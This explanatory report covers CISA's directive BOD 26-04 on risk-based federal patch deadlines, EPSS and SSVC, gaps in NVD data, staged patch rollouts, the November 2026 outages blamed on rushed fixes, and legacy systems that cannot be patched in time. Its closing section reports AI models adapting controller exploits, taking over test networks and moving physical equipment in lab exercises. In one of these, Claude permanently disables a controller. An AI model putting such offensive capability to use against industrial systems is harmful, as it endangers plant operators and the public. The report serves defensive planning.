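Two older directives had each set deadlines for fixing certain flaws. Bright Defense's *CISA BOD 26-04 Accelerates Federal Patching* gives their dates and scope. BOD 19-02, of April 2019, covered flaws with high or critical scores on systems connected to the internet. Agencies had 15 days to fix a critical flaw and 30 days to fix a high one. BOD 22-01, of November 2021, covered flaws in the KEV catalog on any system, connected to the internet or not. Agencies had two weeks by default, or six months if the CVE identifier dated from before 2021, but CISA could shorten either deadline in an emergency.

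CISA granted no waivers under BOD 22-01, and an agency that couldn't patch a system in time had to take it off the network or isolate it. But the default deadline depended on the age of the flaw's identifier, not on where the software ran or how much an attacker would gain. Agencies had six months to fix a ten-year-old flaw in a public login system but two weeks to fix a new one in a disconnected laptop.

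Three catalog entries show how the deadlines have changed. ComplianceHub.Wiki describes a 2026 flaw in NetScaler, which many organisations use for remote access, and a 2019 flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database, both with three-day deadlines. A 2015 flaw in libuser, a Linux component, was given two weeks because attackers can use it only if they are already on the machine. Under the old defaults, the deadline would have been two weeks for the NetScaler flaw and six months for the other two.

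The new directive also ends the federal requirement to rank flaws by CVSS (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). Agencies may still use the score for other purposes.

### Sorting five flaws at a benefits agency

Suppose the federal agency that runs the benefits site learns of five flaws on the same morning. The table lists them from highest score to lowest. The flaws and scores are invented.

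| Where the flaw is | CVSS | In KEV? | Exposed? | Automatable? | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docslot, on the public benefits site | 9.8 | No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Letter-printing server | 9.0 | No | No | No | Total | Next upgrade |
| Operating system on staff laptops | 7.8 | Yes | No | No | Total | 14 days |
| Remote-access gateway | 7.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days |
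| File-transfer server | 7.2 | Yes | Yes | No | Total | 3 days and check |

A team that fixed the highest-scoring flaws first would fix the printing server second and the file-transfer server last. The directive puts the printing server last instead. The file-transfer server is tied for the shortest deadline and is the only system that also needs the check for intruders.

The file-transfer flaw scores only 7.2 because the attacker needs an administrator's password, but attackers steal passwords or use another flaw to get around them. The KEV listing shows that somebody has at least tried to use the file-transfer flaw. The printing flaw scores 9.0 because it would give an attacker complete control, but the attacker would already have to be inside the network and set up some unusual conditions.

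The older directives would have worked better here than the scores, because they set no deadline for the printing server, which was neither in the catalog nor on the internet. But they would have given Docslot 15 days and the other three 14, so they would barely have ranked the urgent flaws.

Three of the five now share a three-day deadline, and the directive doesn't rank them further. It would be sensible to fix the gateway and the file-transfer server first, since attackers are already interested in both, and to turn off uploads on the benefits site in the meantime.

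The exposure rule can remove the requirement for a check that is still needed. Suppose the agency disconnects the file-transfer server from the internet at noon. The flaw is now catalogued, unexposed and not automatable, so the deadline becomes 14 days and the table, read literally, no longer requires a check. The agency should still run one, because the server was exposed all morning and possibly for months before that.

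The printing server can wait only because outsiders can't reach it. If an intruder breaks into the file-transfer server and the two machines share a network, the printing flaw becomes useful to the intruder. Deferring internal flaws is much safer in an organisation that separates its networks and fixes its exposed systems on time.

### How much can wait

CISA argues that agencies can meet the short deadlines because so few flaws have them. According to CyberScoop, 1% of flaws at one large agency CISA analysed needed fixing within three days, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. AFCEA reports much the same figures for federal agencies in general, but CyberScoop's account is more specific, so it's safer to treat the figures as one agency's results.

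The city from the backlog example, which gets 120 new findings a week and repairs 40, isn't bound by the directive but could adopt its table. If the city had the same mix of findings as CISA's agency, about one a week would need action within three days, and 72 could wait for an upgrade the city already planned. That would leave 48 findings a week with a deadline, so the queue would grow by eight a week instead of 80.

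These savings depend heavily on whether attackers can reliably automate an attack, because both "next upgrade" outcomes in the table are for flaws where they can't. If AI agents become able to carry out all four steps against most flaws, the 72 deferred findings would each get a 60-day deadline, and the city's queue would again grow by 80 a week.

In its rules, FedRAMP already tells cloud providers to assume that an exploit is automatable unless they have evidence that it isn't. This is a reasonable precaution given how well frontier models now write exploits. For agencies, though, much depends on whether CISA marks each flaw as automatable, and on whether it revises old entries as models improve.

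Some experts doubt that agencies can meet the three-day deadline even at present volumes. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's KEV catalog and now works for the security company runZero, expects such deadlines to be frequent. CyberScoop quotes him as "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can keep to them. Lawyers at Wiley Rein call the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* and worry that people will mistake them for a standard that every company should meet. But Butera says CISA chose three days over 24 hours because agencies can manage three.

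Beardsley and Butera could both be right. One flaw in a hundred is a small share, but three days is very little time to fix a flaw in a product that an agency runs on two thousand servers.

### Other ways to sort: SSVC and EPSS

The directive's table is an example of a broader method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). An organisation using SSVC answers a short series of questions about a flaw to decide what action to take, whereas CVSS gives the flaw a number. Different organisations can ask different questions.

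CISA's earlier, general-purpose version has five questions, according to Security Magazine. Three resemble the directive's: whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate it, and how much control they gain. The other two are how much the organisation's mission depends on the affected system and how much an attack would harm public well-being. The possible results, from least to most urgent, are Track, Track*, Attend and Act.

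BOD 26-04 drops the questions about mission and public harm and adds one about exposure. This makes the answers faster to get and easier to audit, since a scanner can test exposure but not effects on public well-being. However, the directive's table gives a hospital's canteen menu system and its laboratory results system the same deadline if both run on unexposed servers with the same flaw. Hospitals, water utilities and transport operators could start from the table and move up any system whose failure could hurt people.

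The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw somewhere in the world within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, publishes daily estimates for flaws with CVE identifiers. They come from a statistical model trained on records of past attacks and on features of each flaw, such as the type of product and whether exploit code is public.

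Two measures show how well a rule like "fix everything above 10%" performs:

coverage = exploited flaws that the rule selects ÷ all exploited flaws

efficiency = exploited flaws that the rule selects ÷ all flaws that the rule selects

A rule with low coverage misses flaws attackers use, and one with low efficiency has staff spend their time on flaws nobody attacks. A team that fixes everything has perfect coverage, but if attackers exploit fewer than 4% of flaws, its efficiency is below 4%.

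FIRST compared two rules for choosing which flaws to fix, using attacks observed in October 2023. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS severity score of 7 or more meant fixing 57% of all flaws. This covered 82% of the exploited flaws, but only 4% of the flaws fixed were exploited. Fixing every flaw with an EPSS exploitation probability of 10% or more meant fixing 2.7% of all flaws, about one-twentieth as many. This covered 63% of the exploited flaws, and 65% of the flaws fixed were exploited.

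FIRST's test is good evidence that choosing flaws by severity is wasteful, but weaker evidence for relying on EPSS alone. FIRST was testing its own product, and the EPSS rule missed more than a third of the exploited flaws. The test also predates models that can write exploits cheaply. Because EPSS bases its forecasts on past attacks, they may be slow to adjust if attackers start using kinds of flaws they used to ignore.

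Many flaws that are each unlikely to be exploited can also add up to a sizeable risk. If an organisation defers 100 flaws, each with a 1% chance of being exploited somewhere in the next month, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the flaws are independent. The attack may well happen at another organisation.

EPSS doesn't account for whether a system is exposed or important, while the directive's table leaves out how likely attackers are to try a flaw next. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted by Mascellino, recommends combining KEV status, EPSS and local knowledge. One practical way to do this is to take deadlines from the table and use EPSS to rank flaws that share a deadline, especially the 60-day ones.

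### Does the KEV catalog react too late?

A list of flaws that attackers have already used can't protect the first victims. CISA's figures from 2021, before AI models could write exploits, show that 42% of exploited flaws came under attack on the day of disclosure, half within two days and 75% within 28 days.

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for adding a flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities: the flaw has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence of active exploitation, and affected organisations have a clear action to take, such as installing an update. Attempted exploitation counts as active, so CISA can list a flaw after an attacker runs exploit code against a honeypot (a decoy machine), even if no one has been harmed. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA applied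 this rule in October 2026, when it listed two widely publicised flaws in the PHP programming language without saying whether any attack had succeeded.

CISA says it updates the catalog within 24 hours of learning that a flaw has been exploited. But somebody has to notice the attack first, and the evidence has to reach CISA from security companies, researchers, other governments or its own analysts. CISA also holds back a listing if it isn't sure a report is accurate. A flaw that an intruder uses quietly against a few targets may stay out of the catalog for months.

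Scanning for vulnerable machines and publishing a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates a flaw, don't count as exploitation. That distinction made sense when most such code needed a good deal of work before criminals could use it, but it is harder to defend now that an AI model can do much of that work. By the time the first attempt reaches a honeypot, the same attacker may have tried thousands of real servers.

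The better answer is that the directive also sets deadlines for flaws outside the catalog. A flaw that is exposed, can be exploited automatically and gives an attacker total control must be fixed within three days, whether or not anybody has exploited it. Those are the flaws that attackers can exploit most quickly and widely. The objection is therefore strong against organisations that patch only what is in the catalog, as many did under BOD 22-01, but weaker against those that use the whole table.

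Half of the exploited flaws in CISA's 2021 data came under attack within two days, sooner than even the shortest deadline. The table requires no check for intruders until a flaw is in the catalog, so the benefits agency could patch Docslot on time, on the third day, and miss an intruder who got in on the first day. Wiley Rein's lawyers note that CISA's guidance doesn't address flaws that attackers exploit before the catalog lists them, or flaws that have no patch. An agency would be wise to run the check for any flaw with a three-day deadline, and to run it again if CISA later lists a flaw the agency has already patched.

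AI also finds a growing number of flaws that the table can't sort. If the agency uses a model to search its own benefits software, the flaws it finds will normally have no CVE identifier, so they can't enter the catalog and CISA won't publish answers about them. The agency's staff can still ask the same four questions, but they will have to answer all of them themselves.

### The data behind the answers

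Most organisations don't research each flaw themselves. They rely on public records, to which other bodies add details such as the affected products and a severity score. This work is called enrichment. In the United States the main source of these details has been the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and that NIST, unable to keep up, has automatically added details only to priority flaws since 15 April 2026. These are flaws in the KEV catalog, in software that the federal government uses, or in software that meets a 2021 executive order's definition of critical. Other flaws still appear in the database but may have no added details.

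NIST has also largely given up on its backlog of unenriched flaws, which began to build in early 2024. VPN Central's *NIST shifts NVD to a risk-based model as CVE volume keeps climbing* reports that those published before 1 March 2026 now have the status "Not Scheduled". NIST may still return to some of them. KEV entries were never part of the backlog, because NIST always handled them first.

Federal agencies lose relatively little, since the priorities match their software and CISA supplies three of the four answers. Hospitals, utilities and cities are more at risk. A scheduling system that only small hospitals use, or a control program for water pumps, may well fall outside all three priorities. An operator that waits for an NVD score before acting on a flaw in such software could wait indefinitely, and a scanner that depends on the NVD's product names could miss the flaw.

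Relying on CISA instead also has problems. Wiley Rein's lawyers warn that the information on automation and control may be incomplete or hard to verify, and Calderone points to deep cuts in CISA's budget and workforce. The safest default is FedRAMP's, which is to assume that attackers can automate the exploit if the answer is missing. A cautious team would also assume that the exploit gives them total control. This creates some unnecessary work, but otherwise a team could allow 60 days to fix a dangerous flaw on an exposed system just because information was missing.

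MITRE has acknowledged that 87% of the CVE records it recently issued carry the wrong publication time (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). In 2027, it plans to shut down the old system that caused the errors. An agency that measures how fast it responds should count from when it learned of the flaw, and keep its own record of that time.

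Two efforts to repair the system are at an early stage, and neither will give operators better data this winter. In August 2026, NIST asked for public comments on modernising the database for AI-driven research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In September, CISA published a framework for improving the quality of CVE records (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

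### Compliance as the December date arrives

Agencies don't have to meet the new deadlines in every case until 7 December 2026, so no one can measure compliance with the full table before then. Many have had some practice with short deadlines, since CISA had set three-day deadlines for 31 catalog entries by June, according to runZero's count.

The record under the older rules gives limited guidance. BOD 22-01 required agencies to report on their KEV flaws but didn't penalise those that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws doesn't show how well federal agencies did, because it covers companies of every kind, most of which had no legal duty to fix them.

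Calderone asks who will make sure that agencies assess their risks honestly and don't just tick boxes. This matters most for the exposure question, which the agency answers itself. If a flaw is outside the catalog, gives attackers total control and can be exploited automatically, answering "no" extends the deadline from three days to 60. CISA's outside scans can catch some wrong answers, and the quarterly attestation at least puts an official's name on the list of exposed addresses.

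Cloud providers face a much clearer penalty. FedRAMP had planned to make its new vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. After CISA issued the directive, FedRAMP brought the date forward to 7 December 2026. Providers that aren't ready can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 if they follow a corrective plan, and FedRAMP will notify every agency that they are doing so. After that date, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow the rules.

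## Installing fixes quickly without breaking services

A patch changes software that people are using, so it can break the service it is meant to protect. That risk grows with the number of patches. In November 2026, after a series of large outages in the United States, members of Congress began asking whether organisations were patching too much at once.

### A staged rollout, step by step

A staged rollout is the usual way to install a patch quickly while limiting the damage if it goes wrong. Staff patch a few machines, watch them, and then patch the rest. If the federal benefits agency runs Docslot, the invented upload component, on 200 servers, a faulty patch caught at the first stage would affect only a few of them.

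The agency first needs an inventory of which machines run Docslot, what depends on them and who can approve a restart. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Are you ready for the patch wave?* puts this step first. Staff have time to look for unlisted machines, such as two servers left over from an old pilot project, when urgent fixes arrive every few months, but if fixes arrive every day they only have time to patch the machines on the list.

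Next, staff install the patch on a test copy of the live system. They restart the copy, upload a document, submit a claim and check that the claim reaches the payments system. If the agency has only one test copy, patches soon have to wait. Testers may then try several patches together, and if the test fails, they can't tell which patch caused it. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, quoted in *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), admits that teams don't always have time to test every update fully.

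The patch then goes to a small first group of live servers, often called canaries, because real users do things that testers don't think of. A small group mostly catches common faults, though. If a fault affects one server in 50, the chance that none of four canaries has it is 0.98⁴, or 92%. With 20 canaries the chance is still 67%. Some systems, such as a single payments database, have no harmless place to start.

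Staff use health checks to decide whether to continue the rollout. They choose the measures in advance, such as error rates and the number of claims completed per hour, and stop if any of them crosses a set limit. The canaries, which are the first machines to get the fix, should run through at least one busy period before the rollout continues. But if five changes went live that morning, staff can't tell from a rise in errors alone which one to undo.

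In the wider release, the patch goes to perhaps 20 servers, then 100, then all 200. Staff restart them in turn so that enough stay up to carry the load. The number of rollouts in progress equals the number started each week multiplied by the weeks each one takes. If an agency starts three a week and each takes two weeks, it has six in progress. If it starts 20 a week, it has 40, and some of them will involve the same servers.

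If a patch breaks a service, staff roll back to the version that worked. This also brings back the flaw, so they need a compensating control ready, such as turning off uploads. Rollback gets harder as patches pile up, because removing one may mean removing later ones that depend on it. An update that changed a database's format may be impossible to reverse without losing data entered since.

Finally, staff verify that all 200 servers are running the fixed version. Many patches take effect only after a restart, so a server with the fix installed may still be running the old version. A busy team can easily skip this check, since the site looks fine and somebody has already closed the ticket.

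### The UK's "patch wave" advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations on 1 May 2026 to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, gave the warning in a blog post. He expects a "forced correction" of weaknesses that built up while the industry put short-term gains ahead of resilience.

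The advice in Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* is that organisations should first update internet-facing technology at the edge of their networks, then work inwards through cloud services to on-premises machines. If they can't update everything, they should prioritise exposed systems, then critical security systems. They should bring an update forward when attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and replace systems that no longer receive updates.

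The NCSC also wants organisations to "update by default" and turn on automatic updates wherever possible, according to National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’*. It also recommends hot patching, which iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* describes as updating without a restart or other interruption to the service. Where neither is available, organisations should plan for frequent, large updates and decide beforehand how much disruption they will accept.

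The NCSC's earlier guidance set target times for installing fixes. Qualys (2024), a company that sells vulnerability scanners, lists them as five days for internet-facing systems, seven for operating systems and applications, and 14 for internal or isolated systems. The average UK business was taking 17 days to fix external flaws and 15 to fix internal ones. So even before the patch wave, businesses were taking more than three times as long as the NCSC wanted to fix internet-facing systems, which mattered most.

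Automatic updates suit office laptops and web browsers, where one broken machine does little harm. But they can remove the organisation's own canary stage, so a faulty update from a vendor may break every laptop on the same morning. A sensible compromise is to let a tenth of the laptops update at once and the rest a day later.

Safety-critical systems, such as the hospital's ventilation controller in the Docslot example, need an exception. Computer Weekly's account of the May advice doesn't mention one, but according to The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default*, the NCSC's fuller guidance covers reasons not to update and makes the business, not the security team, responsible for the risk of not updating. For the ventilation controller, a hospital manager would sign the exception, and the record would list the compensating control and the next planned shutdown.

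In an interview with Wilson and Gray (2026), *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*, Whitehouse said he thinks speed alone won't be enough, and that organisations also need to expose fewer systems to the internet and design their networks better. Staff have more time to test fixes for systems that can't be reached from the internet.

### The outages of November 2026

The patch wave had arrived by autumn. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Then five large services failed within about a week. Nobody disputes the outages, but the evidence about their causes varies widely.

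| Service | Date in November 2026 | Did a security patch cause the outage? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12 | Not established. Microsoft said the outage did not stem from AI |
| US air traffic network | 13 | No. A contractor was installing a new router |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 | Unnamed sources and a senator's office say so. The bank cited a "technical issue" |
| NSA classified network | 17 to 19 | The director of national intelligence says so. The NSA has not confirmed it |
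| Apple iCloud and Apple Pay | By 18 | Not established |

None of the companies or agencies called its outage an attack. Most blamed system upgrades that went wrong, according to a Journal report cited by Stanciuc. An upgrade may or may not include a security fix, so the report doesn't establish whether one caused the outage at Microsoft or Apple.

The aviation outage is the best documented. According to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures nationwide at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. About 1,000 connection attempts were hitting its network every four to five seconds, disrupting radar feeds and aircraft communications at 17 of its 22 en route control centres.

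L3Harris, the contractor that operates the network, had been installing a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The network recovered after L3Harris blocked that site and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. All of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports more than 18,000 flight disruptions over three days, affecting 1.5 million passengers.

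FAA head Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that a technician first tried to install the equipment on 21 October, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). The equipment was installed on 13 November despite a problem with the fibre-optic line, according to Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026).

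L3Harris blames the FAA's nationwide ground stop on an incompatibility between two types of router, which it says a recent change from copper to fibre made worse. According to Burke's *L3Harris Technologies* (2026), the company says years of testing had not revealed the problem. HPE, which made the device that L3Harris installed, says the device worked exactly as configured. The inquiry may not be over. EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that an unnamed person familiar with the inquiry told The Washington Post that investigators had made no final determination.

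None of these accounts involved a security patch, but a patch could cause the same kind of failure. A device at El Dorado could flood a network shared by control centres across the country, even though the site looked like a small, remote place to try a change. The FAA has since turned off the broadcast function on the routers where the flood began and on about 60 similar ones. Before choosing the first group of machines to change, staff need to consider how far a fault could spread as well as how many machines are in the group.

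An outage at the National Security Agency (NSA) has a much stronger link to patching. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports three days of trouble on NSANet, which staff use to share classified information. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said that systems had failed to "come back up when you patch them as expected" after maintenance affecting the PHP programming language. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites multiple sources who agree with Clayton about the cause.

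The NSA more vaguely described a temporary decline in performance during scheduled maintenance and didn't name PHP, according to EconoTimes' *Clayton Says U.S. Outages Show No Signs of a Coordinated Cyberattack* (2026). On 18 November it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw (Matishak, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, 2026). CISA's three-day deadlines can't be to blame, because they don't apply to national security systems.

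The explanation for the bank outage is less well supported. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reports that Chase said a technical issue was slowing some transactions and that it was not a cyberattack. The bank resolved the issue within hours. Forlini writes that Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages, but Bussewitz and Sweet report that Bank of America's services were working and that customers were having difficulty sending money to Chase.

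Three people familiar with private talks told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had blamed their outages on rushed fixes for AI-found flaws, according to Stanciuc, whose outlet had not verified the report. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked the outages to botched patches, Forlini reports. These accounts may not be independent, since Warner's office could have heard the same briefings. But the explanation is plausible, because Bank of America had disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

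On 18 November the House Homeland Security Committee questioned Clayton, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin and FBI Deputy Director Christopher Raia. All three said there was no evidence that attackers had caused the outages or were taking advantage of the time it takes to install patches (Starks, 2026, *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*). They repeatedly cited patching as a cause, but did not say that AI had found the flaws.

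Clayton called the incidents "unrelated". Representative James Walkinshaw replied that they were no coincidence, because everyone was "frantically patching systems". Clayton's answer doesn't rule that out, since several organisations can break their own systems for the same reason without the failures being technically connected. But the ground stop doesn't fit Walkinshaw's explanation, because the router was part of a modernisation programme and L3Harris would presumably have installed it even if AI had found no flaws.

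### How long to test a patch

A longer test makes an outage less likely but leaves the flaw open for longer. Let d be the number of days an organisation tests a patch before installing it. Let p(d) be the chance of a breach before installation, which rises with d, and q(d) the chance that the patch causes an outage, which falls with d. The expected cost is

C(d) = p(d) × breach cost + q(d) × outage cost

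An organisation should keep testing a fix as long as another day of testing reduces the expected harm from an outage by more than it increases the expected harm from a breach.

The numbers below are invented. Each day of testing catches half of the remaining faults, so it halves the chance of an outage. The web server is open to the internet. The payments core, which processes all the organisation's payments, is on an internal network.

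| Invented assumption | Exposed web server | Payments core |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach, per day of delay | 1% | 0.02% |
| Cost of a breach | $2 million | $50 million |
| Chance of an outage if nobody tests the patch | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of an outage | $500,000 | $20 million |

| Days of testing | Expected cost, web server | Expected cost, payments core |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $2,000,000 |
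| 1 | **$45,000** | $1,010,000 |
| 3 | $66,000 | $280,000 |
| 7 | $140,000 | **$86,000** |
| 14 | $280,000 | $140,000 |

For the web server, each day of delay adds $20,000 in expected breach costs (1% of $2 million). The first day of testing is worthwhile because it saves $25,000 in expected outage costs, but a second would save only $12,500. For the payments core, each day of delay adds $10,000 in expected breach costs. Testing is worthwhile through the seventh day, which saves about $15,600, but an eighth would save only $7,800.

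The payments core's patch gets a week of testing and the web server's gets a day, because attackers are far less likely to reach the payments core and an outage there costs 40 times as much. This holds even though a breach of the payments core costs 25 times as much as a breach of the web server. If attackers got inside the network and the daily chance of a breach rose to 0.8%, the best testing time would fall to two days. The expected cost would then be $1.3 million, so the organisation should look for a way to isolate the system before fine-tuning the testing time.

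When the test team is overloaded, the best testing time becomes shorter for the web server and longer for the payments core. Suppose each day of testing catches only a quarter of the remaining faults. It is then best to install the web server's patch without testing, because the first day of testing would save only $12,500. The payments core needs 14 days of testing, and its expected cost doubles to about $176,000.

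Faster recovery can lower expected costs more than testing can. If good rollback cuts the cost of a web server outage from $500,000 to $100,000, the agency should install the patch immediately, and its expected cost falls from $45,000 to $10,000, far lower than any amount of testing achieves in the original example.

Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, so the formula is more useful for comparing systems than for setting an exact date. A federal agency must treat CISA's deadline as an upper limit on d. The formula covers one patch at a time, so it leaves out the extra damage when several systems fail together, which worries Warner.

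### Is the pace worth the outages?

Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House intelligence committee, accepts that faster patching could cause more frequent outages, but calls the recent "breakneck pace" vital to securing the country's IT. Warner, his Senate counterpart, says that organisations feel pressure to patch immediately, "often all at once", and that their systems were not built for so much change.

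The arithmetic supports Warner's concern. Suppose each change to a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious outage, independently of the others. An organisation that makes 100 changes a month then has about a 10% chance of at least one. If it makes 800, the chance is 55%, even if staff are just as careful with each change. Microsoft's monthly count of fixes has risen about eightfold, but the number of changes should rise by less because one update can contain many fixes.

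Himes has the better case for systems that face the internet, which attackers may target within days of a flaw's disclosure. If a patch causes an outage, staff can usually end it by removing the patch, but they can't undo a theft of records. Steinhauer compares patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but much better than a collapse. He hopes the number of flaws will peak and then fall as organisations fix the underlying problems.

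Outages also get more attention than the break-ins that patches prevent. Of the five failures in November, only the NSA's has a named official on record attributing it to patching. The agency's Georgia site also had interruptions, but two sources told Matishak that intelligence work there did not suffer. This is weak evidence for slowing patching in general, and Warner did not call for that in these remarks. His point about everyone patching at once is strongest for networks and payment systems that many institutions share, where one failure can stop them all.

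In *‘What the hell is going on?’*, Geller (2026) expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems that were not designed for current threats. Patching those systems more slowly would only postpone the problem.

### What officials can change

Deadlines can cause many agencies to patch at the same time. When CISA adds a flaw to its KEV catalog, the patching period starts for every federal civilian agency at once, so a hundred agencies may restart the same product within three days. They could agree on an order within that period. A few agencies with good test systems would go first and report problems within hours, and two agencies that rely on each other's services would avoid patching on the same night. The gaps between agencies should be short for exposed systems, because attackers can study the published patch while later agencies wait.

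Many organisations freeze changes during critical periods such as the last week of benefits enrolment. A total freeze is risky when patches are arriving quickly. If a department normally installs 30 updates a week, a two-week freeze leaves 60 waiting, and staff will be tempted to install them all on the first day afterwards. Blocking optional changes but allowing urgent security fixes would be safer. That rule would have been useful at the FAA, where a contractor installed a router on a Friday, a busy day for air travel, although the work had no security deadline.

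Spare capacity matters most just after a restart. The NSA's network was working again by its second day of trouble, but managers still staggered employees' arrival times because logging in put the heaviest load on it. If an agency's staff normally log in over two hours but all try within 15 minutes after an outage, the login rate is eight times the usual one. The agency can pay for more capacity or plan to bring people back in groups.

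Agencies also need to know what their contractors are changing. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told Congress on 2 December that his department must watch its contractors more closely, according to the Associated Press' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026). For a shared network, an agency could insist on seeing the rollout plan beforehand, including the conditions that would stop the work, such as a known problem with the line.

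A fallback that staff have practised may be the most valuable preparation. During the ground stop, some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, so controllers could still track aircraft and talk to pilots. A benefits office could rehearse paying urgent claims from the previous day's records, and a hospital could practise running a shift using paper records. Technical staff should also time a full rollback on the test copy, since an untested rollback planned to take 20 minutes may take six hours.

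## Protecting systems that cannot be patched in time

Some systems can't be patched within days, even with a well-planned rollout. Three invented cases show why. A water plant has a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that opens valves and sets the chlorine dose. A hospital has a CT scanner whose workstation runs an old version of Windows. The federal benefits agency from the earlier examples calculates its payments on a mainframe, using programs its staff have been extending since the 1980s.

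### Why these systems miss the deadline

A water plant runs day and night, so engineers wait for a planned shutdown, perhaps once a year, to install new firmware, the software built into the controller. They have to stop the controller and then check that every valve and alarm responds correctly. Even looking for flaws carries some risk, because industrial systems can react badly to unexpected network traffic. According to Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, even a failed attack could disrupt the plant.

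A hospital owns its scanner but generally can't alter the software. It has to wait for the manufacturer to test each update for safety, and often for the manufacturer's engineers to install it. The US Food and Drug Administration generally doesn't require a new review of changes that only strengthen security, so it causes less of this delay than hospitals sometimes blame it for.

The benefits agency may well have a support contract for the mainframe, but the programs on it depend on a database version that the vendor no longer patches. Moving to a newer version means retesting decades of benefit rules, which could take years. Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection for old industrial equipment, says factories also keep such equipment after support ends because replacing it requires long downtime or a costly redesign.

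Governments have many systems that cannot be patched in time. The UK's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that departments had at least 228 legacy systems and that the government did not know how vulnerable they were. In July 2025 the US Government Accountability Office examined the 11 federal legacy systems most in need of modernisation. Four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known security flaws.

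### How well AI models attack industrial equipment

Operators have often left flaws in controllers unpatched because few people had the skill to exploit them. In 2026, Forescout, a company that sells security for industrial devices, tested how far AI has changed that. Its researchers already had a working exploit for one controller and successfully used Claude to adapt it to a similar one. The final stage took eight and a half hours and cost $536 in fees, and a researcher had to keep redirecting Claude from approaches that would not work. When the researchers tried to extend the exploit, Claude permanently disabled the controller. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI.

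Controllers are harder targets than ordinary software. Forescout's researchers had no source code and couldn't watch the program running inside the device. A mistake could also ruin the hardware, whereas an attacker working on a web server can crash a thousand copies of it for almost nothing. GPT-6.2 Astra, by comparison, took over the Zero Energy network without human help, at a median cost of $168. Forescout's result probably understates what the best models can now do with firmware, because it used Claude Opus 4.6, which is older and weaker than Mythos Preview.

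Models seem to do better against industrial networks, where ordinary hacking skills are enough for much of the attack. Cooling Tower, one of AISI's early ranges, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview solved it half as often as the corporate range, which suggests that the industrial steps are harder, though ten attempts at each are too few to be sure. AISI also found that letting models work longer, by raising the limit on the text they could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words), improved results by up to 59% without requiring more skill from the attacker.

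*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes eight scenarios that the consultancy Booz Allen ran in an isolated industrial lab. The models met every objective. They went from a compromised outer defence to the control network in just over 16 minutes, and moved physical equipment. The test is good evidence of how much time a plant's staff would have to react, but because the models started with a foothold, it doesn't show much about how hard it is to get one.

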